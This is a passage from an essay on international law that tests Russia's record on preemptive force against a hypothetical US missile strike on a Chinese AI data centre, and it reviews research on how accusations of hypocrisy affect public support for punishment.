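The raids rule is the narrowest of the three that permit force. In *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative*, Lavrov (2002) sent the UN a statement in which Putin asked the General Staff whether it could strike "reliably identified terrorist bases" while pursuing raiders. Putin also said no operation would be needed if Georgia controlled its territory and prevented attacks from it. An AI laboratory is not a base for raids, so the rule would not justify bombing one. But if criminals used a Russian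 data centre to shut down American hospitals, and Moscow refused to stop them, Washington could quote Putin's statement against Russia almost word for word.

### The Chinese case in detail

Suppose American intelligence agencies conclude that within six months a data centre in northern China will hold an AI system able to design its own successors. China refuses to stop the project or admit inspectors. The United States destroys the building with missiles, killing sixty people, and tells the Security Council that it acted in self-defence because it could never have caught up with China if it had waited.

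Under the Charter rule, Russia's ambassador would have a simple and complete case against the strike, because China had not attacked anyone, the Security Council had not authorized force, and training an AI system is not an armed attack. The ambassador could cite the Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid and would not need to know anything about the Chinese system. Even if American intelligence was right about the system's capabilities, the strike would still be unlawful, because nothing showed that China had decided to attack.

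The American ambassador could reply with the argument Putin made in his speech of 24 February 2022, that the danger was growing, the country's existence was at stake, the other side had rejected reasonable proposals, and delay would have made defence impossible. In some respects the argument would suit the American strike better than it suited the invasion. The Chinese system would be a few months from completion, whereas NATO had made no firm plan to admit Ukraine. Destroying one building also takes far less force than invading a country.

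To object to the strike, Russia would have to either reject the American argument and give up the NATO part of its own case for war, or show a relevant difference between the two attacks.

One possible rule would let a state strike growing threats only in neighbouring countries. It would fit Moscow's record better than any of the four rules above, because Ukraine borders Russia, whereas the United States does not border China, Israel does not border Iraq or Iran, and the Western governments that bombed Syria were far from it. Nikolai Zlobin told RFE/RL in October 2003 that he expected Russia to use preemptive force in its sphere of influence, and compared the idea to the Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But he added that other countries would recognise such a sphere only after political compromise and negotiations with the United States.

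A rule allowing large states to use preemptive force only against their neighbours would make Russia's position consistent, but the UN Charter gives large states no such special rights, and Russian diplomats defend sovereign equality whenever they condemn an American strike. Other states could use the rule too. The United States, for example, could cite it to justify bombing a Russian-built data centre in Mexico. The rule also makes little sense for AI, because a system that can disable a rival's defences over a network is just as dangerous from another continent.

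Moscow could instead stress that China has nuclear weapons, so bombing it could start a catastrophic war, whereas Ukraine had no such weapons when Russia invaded. Russia could make this argument without contradicting itself, and American planners would probably take it most seriously. But the argument concerns the danger of the strike rather than its legality. It also would not apply to Iran, which Moscow defended in 2025 and 2026 although Iran had no nuclear weapons.

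### Sabotage in Russia and a Russian strike on the West

In the malware case Russia would be the victim. Its right to defend itself against an armed attack does not depend on its conduct elsewhere, so its position would be stronger than if it objected on China's behalf. But if the malware only corrupted training data, the Charter rule on force would not cover it, and Russia would have to rely on the rule against intervention. Critics would then cite Russian cyber operations against Ukraine rather than the invasion.

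If Russia bombed a data centre in a NATO country, the best precedent in its own statements would be Putin's reciprocity condition. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran arguably met this condition already, and an American strike on a Chinese data centre would remove most of the doubt.

Russia might condemn the American strike and bomb a Western data centre days later. This would not be a contradiction if Putin's condition is a bargaining position. But Russia could not consistently call the American strike illegal and its own legal, because the legality of both would depend on whether other states' conduct had changed the law.

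Reciprocity applied as a general rule also quickly stops restraining anyone. A Russian strike would be further evidence that states keep striking first, which would permit another American strike, and so on. In his 2003 remarks, Putin offered no way to end this sequence except for everyone to stop at once.

### Moscow's possible defences of its consistency

Russia's simplest defence is that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence. If so, it has followed the UN Charter's rule all along, and its dispute with its critics is about facts. Russia could then object to such a strike without contradicting itself, just as someone who killed in self-defence can condemn murder. But it would have to drop Putin's argument about a danger that would grow over decades, because no fact about NATO could make that danger an imminent attack.

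Russia would also have to apply the same standard of proof to others. Putin's evidence that an attack was coming consisted largely of Ukrainian plans, Western deployments and his reading of his opponents' intentions. If that was enough in 2022, an American president could cite Chinese military plans, chip purchases and a speech about technological supremacy as evidence. If Moscow demanded "indisputable facts" from Washington, as Igor Ivanov did over Iraq, it would have to explain why it produced none before invading Ukraine.

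Another defence is that Russia did not strike first, because Ukraine was already attacking Donetsk and Luhansk when they asked for help. This argument does not require Russia to show that an attack was imminent, and it fits the Charter rule, so it answers the charge of inconsistency better than anything Putin said about NATO. But it depends on the two republics having been states, a premise that other governments overwhelmingly rejected.

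Moscow would also dislike the results if other states used its method. Suppose that Washington recognised Taiwan as a state on Monday, signed a defence treaty with it and received a request for help. On Thursday it bombed the Chinese data centre, saying that China had threatened the island for years and was using the building to plan operations against it. Russia regards Taiwan as part of China and would call the recognition a pretext, but Taiwan has governed itself since 1949 and has a much better claim to statehood than Donetsk had. Russia could point to a real difference, that there was fighting in the Donbas and there is none around Taiwan. But if China and Taiwan exchanged fire even briefly, that difference would largely disappear, and Moscow would have to argue that recognition by one foreign power does not create a state.

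A Russian ambassador who relied on the Donbas argument would also have to admit that much of the war went beyond what it allowed.

Russia could also say that it was only following Western precedent. But Putin condemned as illegal the Western wars he cited in 2022. If he said that those wars had changed the law, he could no longer object to an American strike on China, because the United States would be relying on the same precedents.

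The comparison with the West supports a weaker claim, that Washington has no moral standing to criticise Moscow. That may be fair, but losing the standing to criticise each other does not give either government a right to bomb anyone.

A later Russian government could remove the contradiction by admitting that the invasion was unlawful. It could then object to an AI strike under the Charter rule without having to explain away Russia's own conduct. But states rarely make such admissions, and a government that did would face demands to withdraw and pay for the damage.

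### Whether losing access to technology could be a trigger

In 2003, Sergei Ivanov included the loss of access to vital regions among his triggers for using force. He was probably referring to the former Soviet republics, but the idea could extend to technology, because advanced AI depends on chips that only a few places can make.

On a literal reading, the trigger would not cover export controls. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, which denies it goods rather than entry to a region. A blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, would come closer to meeting the trigger because it would cut other countries off from a place. Under this reading, whether the trigger applies depends on what causes the shortage, even though a Russian laboratory would lack chips in either case.

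Ivanov justified the trigger by the importance of what Russia might lose. That reasoning seems to cover chips as well as oil or a port. A Russian government that believed AI would decide the balance of power could describe chips as essential to the country's survival and claim a right to attack whoever withheld them. China could claim the same right, since American controls restrict its chip purchases too, and the United States could threaten force over Chinese limits on rare earth metals.

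International law supports neither reading. Economic sanctions may break trade agreements, as *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence* notes, but they are unlikely to be a use of force, let alone an armed attack. In a close historical precedent, Japan attacked the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in 1941 after they cut off its oil, and its leaders later pleaded at the Tokyo war crimes trial that economic pressure had forced them to defend themselves. The tribunal rejected the plea in 1948, with the Soviet judge in the majority.

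Ivanov's economic trigger does not appear in later Russian laws and doctrines, so there is little reason to treat it as current policy, and Russia could drop it without losing anything. But if Russia revived the trigger for AI chips, it would weaken its own objection to an American strike, because a rival's lead in AI could threaten the United States at least as seriously as a shortage of chips threatens Russia.

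### Whether anyone would listen

Kowalczewska and Pauli observe that unclean hands can damage a state's credibility when it accuses others, even if they do not defeat its legal claim. The philosopher Alexander Schaefer offers one explanation, described in the University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025). He uses game theory to argue that disapproval of hypocrisy helps people tell genuine criticism from grandstanding. Without it, he says, people who want to cooperate "cannot reliably identify those who share their norms".

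On this account, a hypocrite's criticism may be correct but is weak evidence of how the hypocrite will behave. If Russia condemned an American strike on a Chinese data centre, it could be right about the law, but a NATO government would be unwise to conclude that its own data centres were safe from Russia. The same statement from a country that had never used preventive force would be more reassuring.

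In 2021 political scientists tested how charges of hypocrisy affect public opinion. They gave 2,452 American adults stories in which the US government criticised Russia, Turkey or Germany for mistreating refugees or for secretly funding a candidate in a French election. In some versions the accused country made no comment, and in others it pointed to American misconduct. Mentioning a recent, similar American misdeed cut approval of the US criticism by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10. An older misdeed of the same kind had a somewhat smaller effect. An unrelated misdeed cut approval by 7 points and did not significantly change support for sanctions.

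The effect was about the same size whether the reply came from Russia or Germany. A second experiment, with 3,200 people in January 2022, added US government responses to the charge. Admitting fault or giving more context helped in the refugee story, but none of the responses significantly changed approval in the election story.

These experiments apply most directly to a Russian strike on a Western data centre. If the United States had already bombed a data centre in China, Moscow could cite a recent and almost identical misdeed, and many Americans might become less willing to punish Russia. The experiments apply less to a case in which Washington answered a Russian complaint by mentioning Ukraine, because the researchers measured how Americans judged their own government's criticism, not how Russians or people in third countries would judge criticism from Russia.

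A believable excuse may do more to reduce support for punishing a country than a record of obeying international law. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked about 2,800 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country had invaded its neighbour or abused human rights. Respondents were also told whether the country had usually obeyed international law. They were less willing to punish an invasion when the accused government admitted the attack but said it was defending itself against countries that harboured terrorists. Across both kinds of story, excuses of this type had about 1.5 times the effect of the country's legal record. Calling the law obsolete did not significantly help.

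Statements from UN experts fully cancelled the effect of a false denial but only partly cancelled the effect of an excuse. A government that bombed an AI data centre would probably admit it and claim self-defence. If Russia objected, it would have to overcome that excuse even among people who knew nothing about Ukraine.

Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 foreign-policy officials from nine countries. Excuses made officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia much less willing to punish, but had no significant effect on those from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines. The sample was small, only about 2 per cent of the officials contacted took part, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, an American plea of self-defence would be least persuasive in the countries where Russia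 would most want support.

Governments seem to worry about being accused of hypocrisy. In 1985 the Reagan administration organised a conference in Washington to refute Soviet comparisons between the American invasion of Grenada and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In a 2014 speech in Brussels, President Obama answered Russia's comparison of Crimea with Kosovo and Iraq. Yet the Soviet Union stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and Russia kept Crimea. The experiments suggest that accusations of hypocrisy work by reducing public support, so they probably restrain elected governments more than the Kremlin, which faces no free press or competitive elections.

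Some scholars doubt that it is useful to accuse states of hypocrisy. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* argues that the charge assumes a single, stable actor whom people can expect to be morally consistent over time. That objection is reasonable for countries where power passes between parties, but it is weaker for Russia, where Putin himself threatened Georgia in 2002, condemned the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and ordered the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

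The response to Israel's strike on Osirak suggests how a state compromised by its own use of force can still object successfully. The Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, even though the Soviet Union was at war in Afghanistan. Ireland and Mexico had made the legal case in more detail than the Soviet ambassador, and they had no comparable war to explain. After a strike on a Chinese data centre, Russia would do better to support a resolution drafted by countries like these than to lead the debate itself.
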